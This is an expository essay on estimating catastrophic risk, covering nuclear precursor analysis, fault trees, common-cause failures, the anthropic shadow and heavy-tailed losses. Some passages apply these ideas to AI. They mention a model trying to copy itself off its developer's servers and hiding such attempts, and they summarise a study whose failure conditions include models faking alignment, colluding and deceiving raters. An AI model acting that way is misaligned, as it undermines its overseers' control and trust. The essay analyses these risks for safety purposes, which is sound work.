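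Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to learn from such events, which it calls accident sequence precursors. Its analysts take the faults that occurred and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The commission put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

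Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without core damage. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. If analysts find 20 precursors in that time, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.02, or 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year. This estimate is 150 times lower than the bound and uses far more information. But its accuracy depends on the model that produced the 1 in 1,000 figure, and it leaves out any near miss that nobody noticed or reported.

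The same method gives much less precise results for nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk of nuclear escalation at up to 1 in 100. Spread over 81 years, Kennedy's figures for that one crisis amount to 0.4% to 0.6% a year, close to the Jeffreys estimate, while Bundy's amounts to about 0.01%. Near misses are good evidence that the risk is not zero, but estimating a rate from them requires knowing how likely each one was to lead to war.

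For AI, an obvious precursor would be a model that tried to copy itself out of its developer's servers and failed. Engineers have no equivalent of a reactor risk model to calculate how likely the attempt was to succeed or how much harm would have followed. They could still count such attempts and track the trend, but a falling count would be less reassuring than at a reactor because the AI models might have become better at hiding their attempts.

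### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the selection effect in humanity's record of survival causes people to underestimate natural dangers that could have wiped us out, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that no survivor could observe.

Suppose a huge eruption has probability *P* of happening in a given period, and humanity has probability *Q* of surviving it. Among histories that still contain people at the end of the period, the share with an eruption is

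$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 1 in 11. Survivors would see eruptions in about 9% of periods, although the true rate is 50%, and so would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, that factor grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They suggest looking for evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as craters on the Moon, though those are hard to date.

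Thomas accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion. The formula shows what survivors will probably see if the rate is 50%. But people studying the record need to work out what the rate probably is from what they see, including their own survival.

Using the numbers above, suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which humanity survived. If the rate is 50%, the chance of surviving all 11 periods is about 1 in 700. If the rate is 1 in 11, it is 39%. The full record, including humanity's survival, is about 72 times as likely under the lower rate. Surviving that long is evidence for a low rate, which cancels the correction Ćirković and colleagues wanted to make.

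Thomas supports this with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so she can study its record without a selection effect and should estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way. Jack has the same evidence, and it is hard to see why he should reach a different answer merely because he couldn't have lived to see a worse record. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay, makes a similar point about people who live under a sky whose colour depends on past catastrophes. Once they know their history, the colour gives them no further information about the risk.

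Thomas's argument seems right to the extent that Jack and Jill have the same evidence. Thomas acknowledges that it also depends on a disputed view of how people should treat their own existence as evidence. Philosophers who think we should reason as if we might have been anyone can reach a different result, because the number of people who ever live depends on whether an eruption kills everyone.

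In at least one case the dispute makes little practical difference. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom estimated the rate of events such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy every planet it reached. They based their estimate on the Earth having formed fairly late in the history of the universe, to avoid relying on our survival. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that such events happen at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas counts the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as a clean record, applies the rule of three, and gets 4.5 billion years. The two answers differ by less than a factor of two.

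Survivorship bias is still a serious problem when someone chooses cases because they survived. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack, which would be true however bad the diet was. If the researcher had picked ten people in their youth and all of them had reached 100, the result would be strong evidence for the diet. An insurer that estimates the risk of a ruinous AI failure only from companies still in business makes the same mistake as the researcher who picks centenarians.

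## Calculating the chance of a failure never seen

A nuclear reactor may run for decades without its core melting, but its pumps and valves break down often enough for engineers to count the failures. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses those counts to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. Analysts work out what combination of smaller failures would cause it, then calculate how often that combination should occur.

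### Event trees and fault trees

To estimate the chance that a chemical tank will overheat and explode, analysts start from the explosion and list the initiating events that could lead to it. One is a breakdown of the main cooling pump, which happens about once in ten years.

An event tree traces what could happen after a fault, with a branch at each safeguard for success or failure. For example, if the main pump breaks down, backup cooling should start. If it doesn't, a relief valve should open and let out the pressure. The tank explodes only if both fail.

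A fault tree works backwards from one of these failures to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all happen, and an OR gate joins causes when any one is enough. Suppose the backup system has two pumps, either of which can cool the tank, and both run on the same generator. Backup cooling fails if both pumps fail or the generator fails, so an AND gate joins the two pump failures and an OR gate joins that pair to the generator failure. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together cause the outcome, with none that could be left out. This tree has two, one with both pump failures and one with only the generator failure.

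If each pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and the generator 1 time in 1,000, the chance that backup cooling fails is about

$$(0.01 \times 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011$$

If the relief valve sticks 1 time in 10, the yearly chance of an explosion is 0.1 × 0.0011 × 0.1, or about 1 in 91,000.

Analysts rarely know the inputs exactly, so they give each one a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, one of the methods the National Academies describe, a computer draws a value from each range and calculates the risk, then repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible risks. If the generator's failure rate could be from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300, for example, the chance of an explosion ranges from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 29,000 a year. The simulation accounts for uncertainty about the numbers in the tree, but not for failures the analysts left out.

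A reactor's trees are much larger. Nuclear News' *Helping to solve the puzzle* (2021) reports that many models take hours to solve, and models of fires can take days, even though analysts discard combinations of failures below a chosen frequency. The trees also represent some failures poorly. A valve can leak instead of being fully open or shut, and one tired crew may make several mistakes that the model treats as independent.

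### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose an accident requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that General Electric used this calculation in 1966 to put the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million.

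Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a flood. This is a common-cause failure. If *q* is the chance that one safeguard fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that all three fail is

$$\beta q + \big[(1-\beta)q\big]^3 = 0.0005 + 0.0000009 \approx 0.0005$$

That is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the common cause, so fixing each safeguard's separate faults would barely reduce it.

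A common cause also removes the warning that independent failures give. If the three safeguards are independent and the plant needs them 10,000 times, each will fail about 100 times and any given pair will fail together about once. Engineers can learn a lot from those smaller failures, and the chance that all three ever fail together is only 1%. With the common cause, they should expect about five complete failures in the same period.

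In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 85 billion.

### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

The first full PRA of a nuclear plant began in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, wanted to know how likely a serious accident was, and earlier estimates had been wildly inconsistent. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Hanauer, who helped launch the project, as asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

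The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years and cost about $4 million. It estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of up to a factor of five in either direction. American reactors of the kind it covered had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year, so the study's much lower estimate depended almost entirely on its fault and event trees.

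Critics attacked the study at once, and in 1977 the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues called the method sound in their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), but said the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study had handled common-cause failures poorly, which would make the figure too low, but it had also given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, which would make it too high.

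A fire at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, had shown both problems in March 1975. It knocked out safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because their cables were closer together than the rules allowed. At the worst point the operators had lost control of all 11 relief valves, and their only source of extra water was a pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. The study's main results did not include fire as an important cause of accidents.

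An appendix to the study estimated a 1 in 300 chance that this fire would melt the core. Lewis and colleagues objected that the calculation treated the failure of the last four valves as if it could have come at any moment, when the valves had actually stopped working because their shared air tank ran out. They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol would have roughly a 1 in 7 chance of going 500 miles on the next.

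Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's core-melt figure was probably 12 times too high, which would put the true rate at about 1 in 240,000. It agreed, though, that the stated uncertainty was much too small.

### What happened afterwards

By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core-melt accidents in that time: one near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is a rate of 1 accident in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548.

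Raju counted eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. This figure differs from Rose and Sweeting's partly because of Fukushima, where three reactors melted down. Raju counts three accidents there because each reactor contributed its own years of operation to the total. Rose and Sweeting count one because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Raju also includes several smaller meltdowns. Researchers have to compile their own lists of accidents because the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't publish a full history.

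| Estimate | Core melt or core damage, per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Observed, counting Fukushima once (Rose and Sweeting) | 1 in 3,700 |
| Observed, counting each reactor (Raju) | 1 in 1,900 |
| Calculated, 1975 study | 1 in 20,000 |
| Calculated, later studies of American and German reactors | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 2,900 |
| Calculated by Areva for its EPR design | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Calculated for Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam, India | 1 in 10 million |

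If the 1975 figure had applied to every reactor in the world, the chance of four or more core-melt accidents by 2011 would have been under 1%. But the study covered only American water-cooled reactors. The United States had about 3,700 reactor-years and one accident on Rose and Sweeting's list, Three Mile Island. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident was about 17%, so the American record doesn't refute the study. The record is less consistent with the lower rate of 1 in 240,000, at which the chance would have been under 2%.

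The modern figures look much worse. Raju calculates that if accidents were as rare as 1 in 10 million, the observed number would be almost impossible, and that assuming steady improvements in safety hardly changes this. The comparison isn't quite fair to the newest designs, since no EPR had entered service by then, but it is strong evidence against trusting such low figures merely because they came from a PRA.

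*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports and rejects two replies from the industry. One is that many PRAs cover only normal operation, or only failures that start inside the plant, so critics shouldn't compare them with a record that includes tsunamis. This may justify the calculation, but it also means the result is not the total chance of a meltdown.

The other reply is that plants change after every accident. After Three Mile Island, for example, operators began training on full simulators of their own control rooms, and since Fukushima designers have worked on ways to cool reactors during long power cuts. A plant built today therefore can't be counted as another trial of the same machine. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers still find stable patterns in losses even though their customers also learn from accidents.

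The data partly support both sides. Wheatley and colleagues compiled 174 nuclear accidents and found that the rate of those costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s onward, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of accidents and incidents of all sizes fell from about 1 per 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 per 250 in 2010. If core melts became rarer at the same pace, their rate would have fallen by a factor of 2.5, but Areva's figure is almost 400 times lower than the observed rate. Nuclear News also reports that the calculated rate of core damage at American plants fell greatly over 30 years, but that rate comes from PRAs, so it can't be used to check them.

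### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle very low without a serious calculation. The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

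By then, 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fair rate for mature designs and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew. Because the Shuttle did, they said, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

The managers also treated warning signs as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. The managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong.

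NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, close to the engineers' estimate. The managers' error can hardly be blamed on probabilistic risk assessment, since they had explicitly preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities. But a tiny probability can come from thousands of component tests or merely from confidence in the programme, and outsiders can't tell which unless they see how analysts derived it.

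### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *c* is the calculated risk, *f* the chance that the argument is flawed, and *r* the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the full probability is

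$$(1-f)\,c + f\,r$$

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes one in a million to the total risk, while the possibility that the argument is sound contributes only about one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

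The result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. If that chance were 1 in a million, the total chance of catastrophe would be 2 in a billion, but if it were 1 in 10, the total would be 1 in 10,000. A flaw in an argument doesn't make its conclusion false, and many catastrophes would remain very unlikely even if the argument against them were flawed.

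Ord and colleagues start with retractions to estimate the chance of a flaw. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper faced the same scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher, though physics and engineering may do better than medicine. Experts also miss simple mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

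A mistake in an estimate near 50% could just as easily have made it too high as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion can be far too low and only slightly too high. Ord and colleagues also respond to the objection that no argument could pass this test, since every argument might be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument helps. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. However, arguments that share an assumption can fail together, just as safeguards can.

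The same correction applies to reactors. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis for Kudankulam missed something important and that the true rate of core damage is the 1 in 3,700 that Rose and Sweeting observed worldwide. That possibility alone adds about 1 in 370,000 a year to the risk, which is 27 times the calculated figure.

### Finding the weak points

Engineers kept using PRA because they can use it to decide what to fix even when they don't trust the total failure probability it produces. In the tank example, the generator accounts for 91% of the chance that backup cooling fails. Adding a third pump would lower that chance by only 9%, whereas a second, independent generator would lower it by about 91%. Even if the analysts had the generator's failure rate wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the generator would still be the biggest weakness.

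As Johnson explains, one standard measure of a system's importance is the share of the risk that involves it, and another is how much the risk would rise if the system were missing. For example, backup cooling would fail about ten times as often without one of the two pumps, and it would always fail without the generator.

The Reactor Safety Study found weaknesses of this kind. The largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor was a check valve problem, which operators had fixed by the time Lewis and colleagues wrote their review. The study also concluded that small leaks and human error mattered a great deal. The committee complained in September 1978 that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match.

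The NRC accepted the committee's criticism of the study's numbers and told its staff to use PRA with caution. About two months later, in March 1979, a small leak and a series of operator errors destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island. An NRC history credits the accident with rescuing PRA, because the study had identified small leaks and operator errors as dangers. That warning is better evidence for the method than any of its totals, since it came before the accident and the NRC could have acted on it.

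The ranking still covers only the failures that analysts put into the trees, and the study did not rank fires like the one at Browns Ferry highly. Lewis and colleagues thought no analyst could prove a set of trees complete. For common causes, they recommended protecting plants directly against a short list of known triggers, including fires, earthquakes, floods and human error. Engineers can add this kind of protection, such as a higher sea wall, before they agree on the probability of a tsunami.

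### Common causes in AI safeguards

AI developers also rely on several imperfect safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 1 time in 10, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

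To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
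- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: developers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

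They then considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique. They used published research and their own reasoning, without running any experiments, to judge which techniques each condition would affect.

| Condition | Techniques likely to fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations | All except Scientist AI | |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
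| A model starts pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wide misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
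| Developers won't accept the cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit easily into current training methods. They also share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer that uses all three has much less protection than three independent methods would provide. For example, a model that pretends to be aligned could deceive both human and AI raters.

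Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses in Dung and Mai's table, but companies may be unwilling to pay for them. Dung and Mai therefore see promise in combining debate, which might expose a deceptive model, with representation engineering, which has few of debate's other weaknesses. Both techniques are still vulnerable to dangerous behaviour in new situations according to the table, although Dung and Mai write in their discussion that representation engineering is not. Whether the two techniques would work together is an open question.

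Some of the paper's other judgements are tentative too. In their table, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. They call the whole analysis exploratory, and they leave out monitoring and safety testing, which might catch failures that the training techniques miss.

The choice of the seven conditions is a further limit. They picked general conditions that could affect many techniques and left out those specific to one, such as the possibility that false claims are easier to argue for in a debate, so some overlap between techniques was almost certain. The table also gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether common causes account for 5% of failures or 90%. Much like the early fault trees for reactors, it identifies shared weaknesses but doesn't give a reliable total.

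Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances, even if it fails more often. In the example of three safeguards with a 5% common cause, adding a fourth that fails 1 time in 100 but shares the common cause leaves the chance of complete failure at about 1 in 2,000. If the fourth instead fails 1 time in 10 but independently of the others, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000.

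## Heavy tails: when the average loss misleads

A single failure can cause most of the losses in a long record. Of the 174 nuclear accidents that Wheatley and colleagues compiled, Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage. Without it, the average cost of an accident falls by more than half. Losses like these have a heavy tail, which means very large ones are common enough to dominate the total.

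### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *x*<sub>m</sub> is the smallest loss in the model, and the exponent α sets how quickly larger losses become rare, with a lower α giving a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is 100 times rarer if α is 2, but only about three times rarer if α is 0.5.

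If α is above 1, the average loss is

$$E[X] = \frac{\alpha\,x_m}{\alpha - 1}$$

If the tail exponent α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. Losses ten times as large are at most ten times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds at least as much to the average as the step before, and the total grows without limit. The variance depends on the square of the loss, so it is finite only if α is above 2. If α is between 1 and 2, an insurer can calculate an expected loss, but the standard deviation is infinite, so the insurer cannot use it to set a risk loading.

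When the average is finite, the largest fraction *q* of losses makes up a share *q*<sup>1−1/α</sup> of the total. The largest 1% of losses therefore make up 10% of the total at α = 2 and about 66% at α = 1.1.

Pooling raises the typical loss per policy when α is below 1. At α = 0.5, the typical total loss grows roughly with the square of the number of policies. An insurer that expands from 100 such policies to 10,000 should expect its typical loss per policy to rise about a hundredfold, because a larger portfolio is more likely to include an enormous loss.

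Growth that feeds on itself can produce heavy tails. Suppose an outbreak keeps doubling until officials contain it. If they have a 60% chance of containing it before each doubling, its average final size is three times its starting size. If the chance is 40%, the tail exponent α is about 0.74 and the average final size is infinite. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail even when its death toll has an infinite mean. Such growth may help explain why, in Steinhardt's count, many of the worst catastrophes came from things that copy themselves.

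### Why a calm record understates the risk

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a minimum of $1 million. The true average is $11 million, but half of all losses are below $1.9 million. An analyst who collects a sample of 100 losses has an even chance of seeing none above $92 million, and samples without such a loss average only about $4 million. With 10,000 losses, the analyst has an even chance of seeing none above $6 billion, and samples without such a loss still average only $6.4 million.

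The average of past losses usually understates the risk, and by a wide margin when the tail is heavy, because most records don't include an extremely large loss. If a record does include one, the average can be too high.

A long period without a major war can occur by chance, even if the underlying risk has not fallen. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Those with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, a gap of at least 60 years has about a 52% chance. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the record neither supports nor refutes a decline in war, which some scholars had inferred from the decades of relative peace since the Second World War.

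### Measured tails

For war deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimated α at about 0.65. When they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, the estimate stayed below 1 in more than 99% of trials. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), they applied a similar method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC and got 0.62.

Wheatley and colleagues found that around 1980, soon after Three Mile Island, the median cost of nuclear accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier, with α at about 0.55. They suggest that better safety measures may have suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones, though more complete reporting of small accidents could also explain part of the change. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the accident record with the industry's safety analyses,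 which implied an α above 2 and therefore a finite mean and variance.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 cyberattacks and outages that each hit several organisations. It measures their size by the number of victims, because claims do not show the full economic loss, and finds an α of 0.74. The tail looks similar when losses are measured in money. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports a mean loss about 160 times the median and higher than 90% of all losses.

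Tail indices for natural catastrophes vary more. A review, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), gives about 0.7 for some wind losses, 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) gives about 1.4 for flood damage.

| Losses | Measured by | α | A tenfold larger loss is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
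| Nuclear accidents since 1980 | Cost | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| Epidemics | Deaths | 0.62 | 4 |
| Wars | Deaths | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| Windstorms | Insured and other losses | 0.7 | 5 |
| Cyber events | Victims | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| Wildfires in Alberta | Cost of fighting them | 0.85 | 7 |
| Floods | Damage | 1.4 | 25 |

These are not typical insurance losses. Several come from papers about infinite means and were chosen because they are extreme. According to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), α is usually assumed to be between 1 and 2 for most major damage insurance.

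A low exponent also makes return periods less reassuring than they look. Henderson and colleagues extend their curve to a $200 billion cyber loss and expect one about every 206 years. They find this encouraging because insurers have coped with natural disasters of that size. But they also expect a $2 trillion loss about every 906 years. Averaged over time, the $200 billion loss costs about $1 billion a year and the $2 trillion loss about $2.2 billion, so the rarer event matters more. The $2 trillion loss is also two and a half times the world's reinsurance capital.

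### The severity of AI incidents

No one appears to have measured α for AI losses in money or lives, because the records seldom include either. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses 1,498 incidents from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracker that records severity only in ordered categories, such as minor, moderate and severe. Analysts can rank incidents by category, but they can't fit a tail without knowing how many minor incidents equal a severe one.

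Severe cases are also scarce. In a set of incidents involving automated vehicles, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rates 96% as negligible or minor and only three as "substantial". *RiskNet* (2026) finds a heavy tail in the number of news reports per AI incident, which measures attention more than harm.

The closest thing to a severity study is *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), which put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight language models. Other models graded each error on a scale up to 4, where 4 is a confident fabrication, and human raters checked a sample. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers about 59% of the time. But in the upper part of the scale, each extra point of severity made errors about 13 times rarer for Ministral and only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek.

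Wang then tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. This was mainly because hard questions made errors of every size more common, so the result shows the danger of relying on easy tests more than the danger of heavy tails. Because the study capped severity at 4, it can't show whether the harm from such errors has a finite average.

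Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail of AI losses is getting heavier. By their index, incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but use grew much faster, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. Over a similar period, the worst cases grew from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy to a lawsuit over false AI search results that allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They concede that the data are noisy and cover only a few years. The largest loss on record also tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the tail stays the same. But nuclear accidents followed a similar pattern after 1980, with fewer accidents and a heavier tail, so a falling incident rate does not by itself show that expected losses are falling.

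There is also a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses how an AI system's sudden jump from one kind of behaviour to another could produce them.

### Unknown tails and missing events

An insurer can price a heavy-tailed risk if it knows the distribution of losses, although people often treat such risks as unknowable. If losses had a minimum of $1 million and an α of 1.5, for instance, a layer of cover that pays the part of a loss between $100 million and $200 million would cost about $59,000 per loss on average. The insurer could price any other layer the same way, though it would need a lot of capital.

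The shape of the tail is usually uncertain. The margin of error on Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of α for epidemics runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, so we can't tell from the data whether the mean is infinite. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fits the same epidemics well. But the mean calculated from Corral's figures is still above 20 million deaths, more than four times the historical average of 4.9 million.

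The estimated exponent can also depend on which losses analysts include. For American catastrophe claims, *Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011) reports an exponent of 0.97 from the largest tenth of claims and about twice that from all of them. Even a curve that fits most of the data well can be wrong about the largest events. Wheatley and colleagues found that the four largest nuclear releases of radiation, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, were bigger than the pattern of smaller releases would predict.

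More data can narrow down the shape of a tail but can't reveal a kind of event nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An insurer can at least attach a rough probability and cost to an imagined bioweapon attack. An exponent fitted to chatbot lawsuits would not help with that estimate, because a different process would cause the loss. For events that nobody has imagined, the first step is to write scenarios.

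### The dismal theorem

In *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change*, Weitzman (2009) combined an uncertain tail with a strong aversion to ruinous loss and found that the expected cost has no upper limit. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

The argument starts from a common model in which an extra unit of consumption *C*, meaning everything people have to live on, is worth *C*<sup>−η</sup>, where η measures aversion to risk. If today's consumption is 1 and η is 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to 1% of today's, and 100 million times as much at 0.01%. If each fall has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the first adds only 0.01 to the expected value of a future unit, but the second adds 100.

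*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the general case. The value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is

$$E[M] = \beta\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

where *y* is the logarithm of future consumption, *f* its probability distribution, and β a discount for waiting. If *f* is a normal distribution with a known spread, disasters become rare faster than their importance grows, and the value is finite.

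But if people have to estimate the spread from limited data, they must average over every spread the data allow, including very large ones. The averaged distribution has power-law tails like the Pareto's. More observations make those tails thinner, but the exponential term in the integral still grows faster than any power law declines, so the integral is infinite. This implies that people should give up any amount of consumption today for one guaranteed unit in the future. Setting a minimum level of consumption makes that unit's value finite, but the value grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero.

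Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently heavy and the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus doubted the second condition, because people accept small risks of death for modest benefits, which they wouldn't do if avoiding death had infinite value. The theorem would also justify unlimited spending to prevent any tiny chance of losing everything, whether from an asteroid or an engineered virus, but no society can spend everything it has on several dangers at once.

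Nordhaus was right that the infinity comes from the model, but the basic idea survives his objection. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Economists can keep the answer finite by putting in a minimum, but the answer then depends heavily on that minimum, as the step from 1% to 0.01% shows, and nobody knows where to set it.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) draws the stronger conclusion that doubts about a model should make people more cautious, because uncertainty raises the risk of ruin. This reverses the common argument that governments should wait for better models before acting. The paper's argument works when only one option carries a risk of ruin, but it is little help when doing without a technology could also end in disaster.

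### Deciding without a reliable average

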